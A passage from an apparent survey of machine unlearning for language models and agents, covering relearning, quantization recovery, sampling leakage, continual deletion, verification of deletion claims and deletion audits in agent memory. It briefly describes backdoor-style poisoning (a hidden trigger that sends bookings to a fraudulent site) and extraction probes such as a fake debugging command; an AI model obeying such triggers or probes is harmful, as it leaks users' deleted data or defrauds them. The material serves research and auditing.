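The 88% applies to facts from pretraining, the long initial training on general text. Invented birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning, were much harder to recover after two of the methods. The recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, though it stayed high after RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31% after the same retraining, so little of the information can have remained after the first two methods. This is more encouraging for Dana, whose conversations also entered the weights through fine-tuning. But the result comes from one dataset, and when the team deliberately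 left the birthdays intact in the lower layers, retraining raised accuracy from 35% to 83%. The difference between fine-tuned and pretrained facts also means that TOFU, which relies on fine-tuned facts, may make methods look more durable than they are on pretrained ones.

Other researchers recovered knowledge without using any of the forgotten facts. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) took models that had undergone unlearning and trained them on ordinary web text. Their performance in biology returned, usually within 100 training steps. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) found similar recovery after training on harmless public text loosely related to the forgotten material.

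The paper on BLUR, a later benchmark, concluded that training on text about the same topic brings back the most unlearned knowledge. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that BLUR's larger datasets had received more training steps. With equal steps, the advantage of same-topic text mostly disappeared, and "lorem ipsum" filler brought back Harry Potter trivia about as well as text about Harry Potter did.

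The researchers then tested the effect of sentence form directly. They made a model unlearn ten TOFU authors, then retrained it either on other questions about those authors or on questions about different authors' names, worded like the forgotten questions. The similarly worded questions consistently brought back more names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions on the same topic recovered nothing, while those with the same form restored names after a few updates. Unlearning had probably suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" more than the name that follows it, so the name came back once training restored the phrase.

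If this holds for agents' logs, routine training could undo Dana's deletion. The entry "Booked 7:42 to Leeds for Dana's commute" has the same form as thousands of other users' entries, so training on next month's logs might revive it.

As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues reword the forget set in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded questions, none of the names came back. The average score on retained authors also rose from 0.16 to 0.31, which is still low for a model that had trained on those very questions.

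### Recovery after compression

Operators often store weights with fewer digits so that a model needs less memory. Zhang and colleagues found that this can reverse unlearning without further training. With unlearning methods that protected the model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Compressing the models to 4 bits per weight raised this to 83%, while compressing them to 8 bits changed it little.

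Compressing a model to 4 bits can erase the changes made by unlearning because it rounds the weights. If the largest weight is 200, 4-bit compression rounds each weight to a multiple of 25, and 8-bit compression rounds to a multiple of about 1.56. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 35. At 8 bits, the two values become about 29.7 and 34.4. At 4 bits, both become 25 and the change disappears. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation and proposes taking the rounding into account during unlearning. Unlearning is prone to this problem because it uses small updates to avoid damaging the model.

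Zhang and colleagues' fix makes larger updates, but only to the parts of the network most involved with the forgotten text. On the Harry Potter novels, it lowered the verbatim recall of a compressed NPO model from 66.0 to 0, but the model's score on retained material also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2. When they combined the fix with gradient difference, a measure of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2 even before compression.

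### Repeated sampling

Most tests check only a model's most likely answer. But deployed models usually choose at random among likely words, and a user can ask again. A model that names Harrow Pike 2% of the time has a 92% chance of doing so at least once in 128 independent attempts.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured this on TOFU. They drew 200 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ answers would contain the forgotten fact:

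| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

They conclude that existing methods create only an illusion of forgetting, but the second row weakens that claim. A model that never saw the data still scored 0.622 with 128 answers, presumably because many answers can be guessed and the automatic scoring is lenient. NPO scored 0.123 above that baseline, while BLUR-NPO, a later variant, stayed below the baseline throughout.

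RULE, the team's own method, repeatedly samples answers during unlearning and adds to the forget set any that leak. Its scores are far below the baseline, which helps if the aim is to keep a fact from coming out. By the standard of retraining, though, RULE goes too far. If a model will guess any employer except Harrow Pike, that omission is a clue to the forgotten fact. RULE was also much less effective on MUSE's news articles, where its score reached 0.50 with 16 answers.

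Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. When the model sampled only from the words that make up the top 20% of probability, TOFU leakage barely rose with more attempts. An operator can control this setting on its own service but not on copies of the model that other people run.

### Poisoned training data

Some forget sets consist of data that an attacker planted. To test whether unlearning removes the traces of such data, Shkabrii and colleagues added random noise to some training examples. After unlearning, they checked whether the noise still correlated with the model's gradients, the directions in which further training would move its weights. The unlearning method PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's original ability, compared with 63% for the best of the other methods.

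This result is encouraging, but random noise isn't a typical attack. An attacker might instead plant an example that teaches an assistant to send bookings to a fraudulent site whenever a certain phrase appears. Shankar and colleagues consider such hidden triggers the hardest to unlearn, and the noise test doesn't show whether unlearning would stop the triggered behavior. Unlearning also needs a list of the poisoned examples, which the operator may not have.

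### Keeping knowledge out of the weights

The most durable results come from never training on the unwanted material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. They flagged suspicious documents with a keyword list and could then use a small classifier to select which to remove. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the removed material, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Filtering caused no measured loss of other abilities.

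The filter used less than 1% of the computation for training. Its main drawback is that applying it to an existing model requires retraining from scratch. The strictest filter also removed over 8% of the pretraining documents, many of them probably harmless. The models could still use dangerous facts that appeared in their context. Similarly, an agent whose weights contain nothing about Harrow Pike can still read the name in its external memory.

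Filtering suits topics that a developer can identify in advance. Nobody knew in March that Dana would ask for deletion in December, but the company could have avoided the problem by leaving users' conversations out of training.

Distillation is a possible compromise. The operator trains a fresh model to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Facts that remain in the old weights but never affect those outputs have no obvious way to reach the new model. However, the new model can copy anything that still leaks into the outputs, as well as the old model's mistakes. The operator must also pay for another large training run, which approximate unlearning was meant to avoid.

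Attempts to make existing weights resist relearning have been less successful. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training can consistently undo earlier techniques of this kind. Deeb and Roger tested one such technique, which adds noise to harmful representations, and recovered the knowledge after trying a wider range of training settings.

### Requests that keep arriving

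An assistant with many users will get deletion requests every week. *SoK* (2025) warns that each round of unlearning often removes well over 3% of a model's retained ability. If each request removed 3% of what remained, the model would keep 54% of that ability after 20 requests and 5% after 100.

Successive unlearning requests do more damage when they overlap. If an earlier request has already weakened the model's memory of a text, unlearning that text again with the same strength changes the model too much. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) calls this "cascading degradation" and found that successive requests did more damage than the same requests handled separately, at a similar level of forgetting. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) adds that every request shrinks the set of retained data that operators use to protect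 the model.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, followed several methods through 300 requests. They scored forgetting as

$$\max\left(0,\;1-\left|\frac{F}{F_0}-1\right|\right),$$

where $F$ measures how well the model reproduces the forgotten data and $F_0$ is the same measure for a model that never trained on them. A score of 1 means that the two match. A model that can no longer produce anything sensible scores 0, because it has overshot. The team scored retention in the same way. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, with forgetting before the slash and retention after it:

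| Method | 60 requests | 300 requests | School maths after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the data | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 58.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.0% |
| NPO | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 50.8% |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 53.0% |
| FIT | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 57.0% |

Gradient ascent had made the model unusable by the first checkpoint. NPO preserved much of the model's general ability but did badly on the data in the test. FIT, the team's own method, performed best, though it also drifted from the reference model. On the larger Qwen3-14B, its forgetting score was still 0.89 after 300 requests, but its maths score was 74.3%, compared with 84.8% for the reference. FIT also had the highest forgetting score after 4-bit compression and after further training on a mixture of retained and unrelated text.

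FIT skips text that repeats earlier requests, chooses a gentler or harsher method for each request, and updates only the quarter of the layers that matter most for that request. Choosing the method mattered most, and without that step the maths score fell to 14.1%. But FIT recognises repeated text by comparing each new request with earlier ones, so the operator has to keep at least embeddings of the deleted text.

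*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) avoids storing the deleted text by restricting each update to directions that shouldn't disturb earlier updates. Models kept more of their abilities with this restriction than with the same unlearning methods alone. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a model forgot 400 TOFU examples over five rounds. Throughout, its results on the forget set stayed close to those of a model retrained without the examples, but five rounds are few compared with months of deletion requests.

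An operator could reduce the number of rounds by batching requests, as long as the wait doesn't become the "undue delay" that Article 17 forbids. *SoK* mentions the option of unlearning the entire list of deleted data each time, rather than building on the previous round. If the operator starts from the original weights each time, errors don't build up across rounds. But the operator must then keep the original model, which still contains the information about Dana's employer, and a copy of everything anyone has asked it to forget.

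## Studies of verification: what can be proved about unlearning

In January, the company tells Dana that it has unlearned her conversations. She might want evidence on three separate questions. Training logs and cryptographic proofs address whether the company ran the procedure. To check whether the model now differs from the old one as it should, an auditor can compare it with a retrained model, run membership tests, or look for markers that users planted in their data. Extraction attempts address whether anyone can still get the name Harrow Pike out of the model.

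Carrying out an unlearning procedure correctly doesn't guarantee that the model forgets the information. A company can run gradient ascent as promised and still leave the fact in the weights. A model retrained without Dana's data can still name the firm if a colleague mentioned it. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) cite a case in which a model passed one test of unlearning and failed another. They warn that a provider could publish only the favorable results.

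### Why the weights alone prove nothing

Inspecting a model's new weights can't show whether a company ran the unlearning procedure, because different datasets can produce the same model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows how a dishonest company could exploit this. In the paper, two datasets are "forgeable" if each can reproduce the other's training runs to within a small error at every step.

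At each training step, the software takes a batch of examples, computes how each would change the weights, and applies the average. Say a batch contains one of Dana's conversations, which would raise a certain weight by 4, and another user's, which would raise it by 2. The step raises the weight by 3, as would a batch of two other conversations that would raise it by 1 and 5. A dishonest company could keep its model, list those two conversations in its training log instead, and claim that it never used Dana's.

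An auditor with the log can recompute each step. If $w_t$ stands for the weights before step $t$, $B'_t$ for the batch listed in the log and $g$ for the update rule, the auditor accepts the step when

$$\lVert w_{t+1}-g(w_t,B'_t)\rVert\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance for rounding differences between computers. A forged batch has to match the real one on every weight at once, so it will usually be slightly off. Larger batches make forgery easier because their averages all lie close to the average for the whole population. For two datasets from the same source, Thudi and colleagues prove that one can forge a given run of $m$ steps on the other, to within $2\varepsilon$ per step, with probability at least

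$$\left[(1-q)(1-q^n)\right]^m,\qquad q=\frac{\sigma^2}{b\varepsilon^2},$$

where $b$ is the batch size, $n$ is the number of batches to choose from, and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the effects of single examples vary. With $\sigma^2$ at 1, $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, ten batches and 100 steps, this is 0.003% for batches of 1,000 and 99% for batches of a million. The first figure is only a lower bound, so it doesn't show that forgery is hard. In an experiment on a small network that reads handwritten digits, the team forged single steps with errors of about $10^{-6}$.

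So neither the weights nor a log of this kind can prove that a record was absent from training. The evidence must also cover how the company chose its batches. Thudi and colleagues also conclude that approximate unlearning is badly defined, since a company could meet the definition without changing its model. This is a fair criticism of definitions that require only that the weights could have come from the remaining data. It applies less to exact and certified unlearning, which concern how likely an honestly run training procedure is to produce each model. A model that could arise from hand-picked batches may be very unlikely with random ones. Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, provided someone verifies that the company used the certified algorithm.

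The theorem shows that forgeable datasets exist, but a particular company's data may not be among them, so the company can't necessarily forge the removal of any record it likes. The model's output can also be evidence against the company. If the model names Dana's old firm and only her conversations mentioned it, that is strong evidence that they influenced the model, even if the log doesn't list them.

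Existing forgeries are also easier to detect than Thudi and colleagues' small errors suggest. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) first measured how much honest recomputation varies. It varies because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different totals. For the digit network, honest errors were about $10^{-8}$ on the same type of processor and $10^{-7}$ on another. Forging whole batches at standard precision produced errors at least 10,000 times the largest honest ones. Forging one example in a large batch was harder to detect, with errors from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest level. These errors were largest for examples the model still predicted badly, so an unusual record is probably the hardest to hide.

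Setting the tolerance is difficult for the auditor. When processors were set to add in a fixed order, recomputing on the original type of processor gave no error, but recomputing on a different type gave errors of up to $10^{-6}$. An auditor using a tolerance of $10^{-8}$ would reject that honest log. But a stricter tolerance leaves much less room for forgery. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that the size of the set of possible forgeries is at most $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the data and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model and data. If $d-r$ is 10, a tolerance 100 times stricter makes this limit ten billion times smaller. However, a very small set could still contain a usable forgery, and the largest network Suliman and colleagues tested had fewer than six million weights.

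### Proving that the procedure ran

Cryptography can replace some of the trust in the log. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) uses short proofs that a computation was done correctly. Checking such a proof is faster than repeating the computation. The company first proves that it trained its model on a particular dataset using an agreed procedure. When Dana asks for deletion, the company proves that it ran the agreed unlearning procedure and that her record isn't in the new dataset. It must also prove every later update, because otherwise it could put the record back.

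The protocol identifies each record by a unique label. A company could therefore enter Dana's conversation again under a fake user's name, and the proof about her original record would still be valid. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem open, because an honest user might happen to submit the same text. They built the system for linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks, all far smaller than a language model.

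A valid proof also doesn't show that the agreed procedure works. Amnesiac unlearning, one of the three implemented procedures, subtracts the changes that a record made to the weights during training. Later training steps built on those changes, so some of the record's influence remains. The company could prove that it had done the subtraction correctly even though Dana's data still affected the model.

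Forgery is possible even with proofs of computation, because a company could provably retrain on data without Dana's record while choosing batches that reproduce the old training steps. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes this choice by selecting batches with randomness that anyone can verify. Its proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing about the data or the model beyond the claim itself. A hidden switch includes or excludes each record, so outsiders can't see which records the company removed or how many.

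Random selection doesn't prevent cheating if another record affects the weights in almost the same way as Dana's, because any batch containing that record can replace one containing hers. The company therefore has to prove how closely the other records' effects match the deleted record's, and the system flags close matches. Hundreds of people may book the 7:42 to Leeds and leave similar records, so a flag doesn't prove cheating. Even a perfect proof of retraining doesn't show that the company uses the new model to answer customers.

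### Membership tests and what chance means

A membership test checks whether a model behaves as if it had trained on certain records, often by measuring how well it predicts them. Researchers usually report the AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random deleted record above a random comparison record. A score of 0.5 means that the test ranks them no better than chance, and many studies take that as a sign of forgetting. That inference is justified only if the comparison records resemble the deleted ones in every other relevant way.

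In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested that assumption by fine-tuning two small language models on sets of 1,000 records and then retraining them without 200 of the records. On abstracts of scientific papers, both retrained models scored 0.47, close to chance. On books, they scored 0.12 and 0.26, so an auditor relying on this test would have rejected the deletion even though the retrained models had never been fine-tuned on the deleted records.

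The comparison books came from a different collection, and the test was probably detecting that difference. When Gulati and Wunder used spare books from the same collection, the score they rechecked rose from 0.26 to 0.52. An audit of Dana's request could go wrong in the same way if it compared her messages from the spring with messages from users who joined in the autumn, after the train timetable had changed.

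A damaged model can also score 0.5, because it predicts everything badly. Gulati and Wunder therefore measure how far the loss on the deleted records has moved towards the retrained model's loss:

$$\text{shift}=\frac{L_{\text{unlearned}}-L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{retrained}}-L_{\text{original}}}.$$

If the loss on Dana's conversations is 2.0 in the original model, 2.5 in the retrained one and 2.4 in the unlearned one, the shift is 0.8. To pass, a model needs a shift of at least 0.5 on the deleted records and at most 0.2 in either direction on the retained ones, measured on the same scale. Its membership score must lie between 0.45 and 0.55, and its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, may rise by at most 10%.

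On the abstracts, retraining passed in all three runs, but no tested version of three approximate methods did. In one series, four of seven gradient ascent settings brought the average membership score into the accepted range, but each of the four raised perplexity on the retained records at least twelvefold. The thresholds are engineering choices, and the largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters. Regardless of the thresholds, a small shift is not evidence of deletion, because a control run with a routine update on 200 new records produced a shift of 0.13 without deleting anything.

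An auditor who has the model from before and after a deletion can also look for the individual records whose loss changed most. In the retrained models, ranking records by this change placed deleted records above retained ones with an AUC above 0.99. Yet many of the flags would be wrong if deletions were rare. If the method detects 97% of deleted records and wrongly flags 1% of the others, then with one deleted record for every 100 retained ones, it produces about one wrong flag for each correct one. Gulati and Wunder project that between 37% and 79% of flags would be correct at that ratio. An employee with both models could use the same comparison to work out who had asked for deletion.

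### Why a membership test can refute a guarantee but not confirm it

Certified unlearning limits how much likelier any outcome can be after unlearning than after retraining, and membership tests can challenge that limit. Suppose a test detects the deleted data in 60% of unlearned models and gives a false alarm for 1% of models that never had the data. Leaving aside sampling error and the small allowance $\delta$, the guarantee requires

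$$0.60\le e^{\varepsilon}\times 0.01,$$

so $\varepsilon$ must be at least 4.1. If the company claimed 1, its claim is false.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, turned this principle into an audit. They repeatedly trained a model on random selections of data, unlearned those selections, and tried to infer from the resulting model which data had been selected. One method's guarantee holds only for convex losses. When they applied the method to an image network, whose loss isn't convex, the audit showed that $\varepsilon$ was at least 142.5, which made the guarantee worthless there.

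A low result is much harder to interpret. For one method with a valid guarantee, the audit's lower bound stayed near zero even when the team set the permitted $\varepsilon$ to 100,000. The method may leak far less than its guarantee allows, or the audit may be too weak to detect the leakage. A simpler audit that made no mistakes also gave a lower bound of zero when it used only ten runs, because ten runs are too few to estimate the error rates precisely.

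Planted markers avoid the need for comparison records. Before training, a user adds examples that teach the model an unusual response to a secret trigger, and after deletion she checks whether the model still gives that response. Dana would have had to add such examples in March. Even then, losing the marker wouldn't show that the model had lost Harrow Pike, since a method can remove either without the other. Wang and colleagues consider such checks unreliable because of forgery, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite work showing that a dishonest provider can game them.

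### A test of the model's internal vectors

Tests of a model's outputs depend on responses that the company controls. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) skipped the unlearning and built responses to pass tests of accuracy, membership and changes in the model's output probabilities. The responses passed 97.0% of the time when the request was to remove a whole class, such as one person's face, and 97.7% of the time when it was to remove individual images. Passing an output test is therefore very weak evidence of unlearning if the company might cheat.

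The team's alternative compares the internal vectors of the original and submitted models. It measures whether different units are active, how far each vector has moved, whether its nearest neighbours have changed, and how closely it still resembles other examples of its kind. The auditor takes the same measurements on similar images that the company was supposed to keep. The model passes if at least two of the four changes are concentrated in the images it was supposed to forget, more than chance would likely explain.

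On average, this test accepted 98.9% of genuine unlearning runs for whole classes and 94.9% for individual images. It rejected 99.5% and 99.8% of deceptive submissions, respectively. The auditor needs both models in a trusted environment that exposes their internal vectors, but doesn't need the weights, gradients or training logs. The test has been tried only on image classifiers, not on language models.

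The accuracy figures measure whether the auditor could tell that an unlearning method had run. An approximate method counted as genuine even if it left some of the information behind. When the company removed only 75% of the images it was supposed to remove before retraining, the test still accepted the result 84% of the time for whole classes and 65% of the time for individual images. The deceptive submissions were designed to fool output tests. A company that knew about the internal test might prepare for it, although Zhou and colleagues argue that this would take far more resources.

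The environment also has to contain the model that customers use. The study assumes this, but an auditor would need separate evidence for it.

### An audit that the provider runs itself

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, take the provider's honesty for granted and study what it could show a user. Their audit score for an answer is the average drop in log-probability between the original model $p_0$ and the unlearned model $p_u$:

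$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\log p_0(y_t)-\log p_u(y_t)\right],$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the tokens of the answer. A token whose probability falls from 50% to 0.5% contributes 4.6. An unlearned model is auditable if this score clearly separates requested data from retained data.

One study tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU and MUSE. In a TOFU comparison of auditability, forgetting, retained ability and resistance to outsiders trying to identify deleted data, no method did well on all four. The proposed remedy has two parts, both based on $G$, the average drop in log-probability per token. First, if $G$ doesn't clearly separate the requested data from the retained data, extra training raises it to at least 6 on the requested data, making each token about 400 times less likely on average, and keeps it near zero on the retained data. Second, the original model drafts an answer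 to each user question. If the draft's $G$ is too high, the system rejects it and tries again without the words in that draft.

These are the averages over the eleven methods, on scales where 1 is best:

| Test | Auditability | Resistance to outsiders | Forgetting | Retained ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 10% forgotten, before | 0.944 | 0.753 | 0.904 | 0.631 |
| TOFU, 10% forgotten, after | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.927 | 0.955 |
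| MUSE news, before | 0.846 | 0.769 | 0.575 | 0.569 |
| MUSE news, after | 0.993 | 0.833 | 0.887 | 0.380 |

The news results show the cost when requested and retained texts overlap, because the filter also blocks correct answers about the retained ones.

This isn't evidence of erasure, because the original model stays in service and still has Harrow Pike in its weights. The system is closer to revocation than to deletion. The extra training directly optimises the audit score, so a high score is nearly inevitable and much less informative. Dana would also have to trust the company's own calculation. Tiwary and colleagues assume that the weights stay secret, and warn that someone who obtained them might use the enlarged gap to extract the data that users had asked to delete.

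### What 300 failed probes show

An auditor can also simply try to get the information out. Suppose she draws 300 questions at random from a large set about Dana's work history, and the model never reveals Harrow Pike. If the true chance of recovery per question is $p$, the chance of 300 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099.$$

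The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that questions drawn this way recover the name less than about 1% of the time. That may not be low enough, since anyone can keep asking. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the auditor would need 2,995 consecutive failures.

The calculation requires the probes to be independent. If the 300 questions were ten questions, each reworded 30 times, and the rewordings always succeeded or failed together, the auditor would have only ten independent results and the upper bound would be 26%.

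The bound also covers only the kind of question that the auditor sampled. If all 300 questions were variations on "Where did Dana work?", they give no bound for "Book my usual train" or for a prompt that an attacker has refined over several days. They also don't cover recovery after further training. Gulati and Wunder make a similar point about membership tests, where a stronger test or an extraction attack could still succeed after a score at chance.

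One success is more informative than hundreds of failures, unless a retrained model names Harrow Pike just as often.

### Access, trust and the claim each method supports

Xue and colleagues divide verification methods into behavioural ones, which use a model's responses, and parametric ones, which use its weights or quantities calculated from them. Someone deciding what evidence to request would find it more useful to compare methods by what the auditor must see and whom she must trust.

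| Method | Access required | Trust assumed | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed training log | Data, saved models and comparable hardware | The company didn't forge batches too well to detect | The listed data could have produced this model |
| Cryptographic proof | The proof and public fingerprints of the data and model | The cryptography is sound, and the company didn't re-enter the data under another name | The agreed procedure ran without the named record |
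| Comparison with a retrained model | Both models and the training data | The retraining followed the original procedure | The models match on the chosen measures |
| Membership test | Output probabilities, suitable comparison records and a retrained model to check them | The company returns the model's real outputs | A high score suggests remaining influence; a score at chance means this test found none |
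| Planted marker | Ordinary queries, and a marker added before training | The company didn't find or imitate the marker's removal | The marker no longer has its effect |
| Internal vectors | Both models in a trusted environment | It contains the model that customers use | The model changed mainly on the requested data |
| Provider's own audit score | Original and unlearned models | The company is honest and its weights stay secret | The company can separate requested from retained data |
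| Extraction probes | Ordinary queries | The auditor gets the same service as everyone else | Recovery is below a stated rate for that kind of query |

Without the company's help, Dana could run only the extraction probes and, if she had planned ahead, a marker check. Thudi and colleagues suggest that a regulator whom users trust could run the checks that need more resources. With access to the company's systems, the regulator could demand proof that the company followed the agreed procedure, then probe the model that customers use to catch cases where the procedure was followed but didn't work. The regulator would still have to audit the agent's external memory separately.

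## Audits of deletion in whole agents

Dana's December request might mean that she wants the agent to erase what she told it in March and everything it derived from that conversation, or that she wants it to be unable to work out where she was employed. An agent can do the first perfectly and still fail at the second, because other records may point to Harrow Pike. Audits of whole agents have tested both by trying to recover deleted information through the agent's records, search, weights and tools.

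### Copies that survive in summaries

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, hid random codes such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 in users' chat histories. The agent's memory held either the raw messages, a list of key facts from each session, or a one-sentence summary of it. After deleting the codes in various ways, the team asked for them directly, asked what the agent remembered about the user, and tried a fake debugging command. These are the shares of codes that Gemma 3 12B still revealed, from a test on 50 histories:

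| What the operator deletes | Raw messages in memory | Key facts in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 21% |
| The code in the original message | 0% | 21% |
| The code in the message and in the summaries | 0% | 0% |

Summarising made leaks less common because the key facts usually left out the code. When they included it, deleting the original did nothing to prevent a leak. Rewriting the summaries from the cleaned messages, removing the code from them, and replacing it with a redaction mark each brought recovery to zero. The survey by Xu and colleagues reports recovery rates of 11% and 10% after rewriting, perhaps from an earlier version of the paper, so rewriting may be the least dependable of the three methods.

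A fact like Dana's employer would probably survive more often than a random code, because summarising is meant to keep facts about the user and a meaningless string is easy to drop. In the team's test of ordinary recall, replacing raw messages with key facts lowered Gemma's score on facts that depend on an exact string from about 40% to 37%, but hardly changed its score on facts it could reword. The deletion test also counted only exact copies of the code, so it would have missed a paraphrase.

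*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) added a control by running two copies of the agent for each invented user. One copy received a secret code, wrote a summary and then deleted the original message. The other went through the same steps with a harmless message instead. If only the first copy can produce the code, the code must have come from the deleted message. This control is a practical version of Garg and colleagues' comparison with a world in which the company never received the data.

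When asked one direct question, Qwen2.5-7B produced the code for 68% of 200 users, and for 64% of another 200 with different kinds of names and message templates. The control copies never produced it. The summary in this test was all the messages joined together, so it still held the full code for three quarters of the users. The model produced the code for 91% of those users in the first set and 85% in the second. For the remaining quarter, the parts of the code had been in separate records from the start, and the model never put them together. Without a summary, the model didn't produce the code for any user.

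In a second experiment, the complete code appeared nowhere in memory, so an operator searching for the deleted string would have found nothing. Its three parts (a region, a word and a number) were in separate records, and a public rule gave the order for joining them. Three small models rebuilt the code for between 62% and 99% of users. When the team removed the number as well, no model produced the full code, but each still revealed the region and the word for at least 66% of users.

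Recovery fell to zero when the software either removed every summary that listed the deleted message as a source or rebuilt those summaries from the other messages. This worked because the benchmark's software recorded every source correctly. Real agents seldom have such complete records, as the work on truth maintenance showed.

The audit also shows how a scoring mistake can look like successful deletion. With the original answer format, Mistral and Phi-3 scored zero on recovery because the scoring program read a different field from the one the prompt specified for the code. Their replies contained the code for 77 and 78 of the 104 users, respectively.

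### Facts that other records imply

Deleting every copy of what Dana said about her employer doesn't remove other records that imply it. Suppose she once mentioned lunch with her manager, Priya, and the agent has a contact card for Priya at Harrow Pike. Neither record names Dana's employer, but anyone who reads both can work it out.

*MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem. The team wrote 456 secrets into 15 fictional conversations, each covering one to three months and averaging 2,893 turns. For every secret, some turns, called the disclosure, state it outright. About eight others, spread over about eight sessions, support it without stating it. These are about ordinary bookings, filings and dinners.

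Let $D$ be the disclosure and $\mathcal{S}$ the collection of smallest sets of evidence that imply the secret. Deleting the turns in $X$ removes the secret only if

$$D\subseteq X \quad\text{and}\quad X\cap S\neq\varnothing \ \text{ for every } S\in\mathcal{S}.$$

So the agent has to delete the disclosure and at least one turn from every combination that reveals the secret. For Dana, deleting either the lunch message or the contact card would stop that pair from revealing her employer. If a payslip notice and a bank entry together also reveal it, the agent has to delete one of those too. The secrets in the benchmark had about 16 such combinations each. Because the combinations overlap, three well-chosen deletions were enough on average, and no secret needed more than five.

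The team tested five memory designs with four models. Two designs keep the original conversation and retrieve either single turns or whole sessions. The other three either add summaries or replace the conversation with rewritten accounts. The team tested three levels of deletion. The first removes the disclosure and everything derived from it. The second also removes the ten turns that the agent's search ranks closest to the user's request. The third has a language model choose which ten of the top twenty to remove.

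After each deletion, the team asked a four-option question about the secret in two ways. First, the agent answered using its own search. Then the same model answered with every surviving record linked to the secret in front of it, which measures residual recovery. The ranges cover all 20 combinations of memory design and model:

| Deletion | Recovered through the agent's search | Residual recovery |
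|---|---|---|
| None | 48–96% | 94–100% |
| Disclosure and its derived records | 17–77% | 85–99% |
| Also the top ten search results | 10–44% | 48–86% |
| Also ten chosen by a model from twenty | 4–33% | 39–76% |

The first level removes the disclosure and the records derived from it, so it does everything that Saleh and colleagues' best method does. Almost every secret was still recoverable from the remaining evidence, which had never depended on the disclosure.

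An agent's failure to answer is poor evidence of forgetting, as the gap between the columns shows. With DeepSeek and a store that retrieves single turns, the agent answered 10.3% of the questions after the last cleanup, but the surviving records held enough information to answer 44.3%. Ordinary questioning therefore missed at least 77% of the secrets the model could still recover, and another query or a better search might find them.

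Residual recovery is a demanding measure, though, because it assumes that somebody has already collected the right records, and the question includes the right answer among its options. It fits a colleague trying to confirm a suspicion better than it fits a stranger. Guessing doesn't explain the results, because the model could decline to answer and never got a question right without the records.

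One of the secrets shows how the cleanup fails. A user asks the agent to forget that a firm the company hired, Arden Advisory, belongs to the wife of its chief financial officer, Ravi Shah. The inference has four links, with two turns supporting each:

| Link | Supporting turns | Search rank |
|---|---|---|
| The company hired Arden | A contract; a note that Ravi, the CFO, hired the firm | 3; 22 |
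| Nina Shah owns Arden | A company filing; her engagement letter | 14; 53 |
| Nina is Ravi's wife | A dinner they host; a booking for their anniversary | 36; 45 |
| Ravi is the CFO | The same note; a staff list | 22; 141 |

Deleting both turns for any one link would be enough to break the chain. The top twenty results included only the contract and the filing, which belong to different links, so deleting them broke neither link. The top thirty also included the note, but the model didn't delete it because it looked like a routine record of a hire. The agent deleted both turns about the marriage only when it had fifty results. A booking at the Arden Hotel and an address on Arden Street ranked among the evidence because they shared words with the request.

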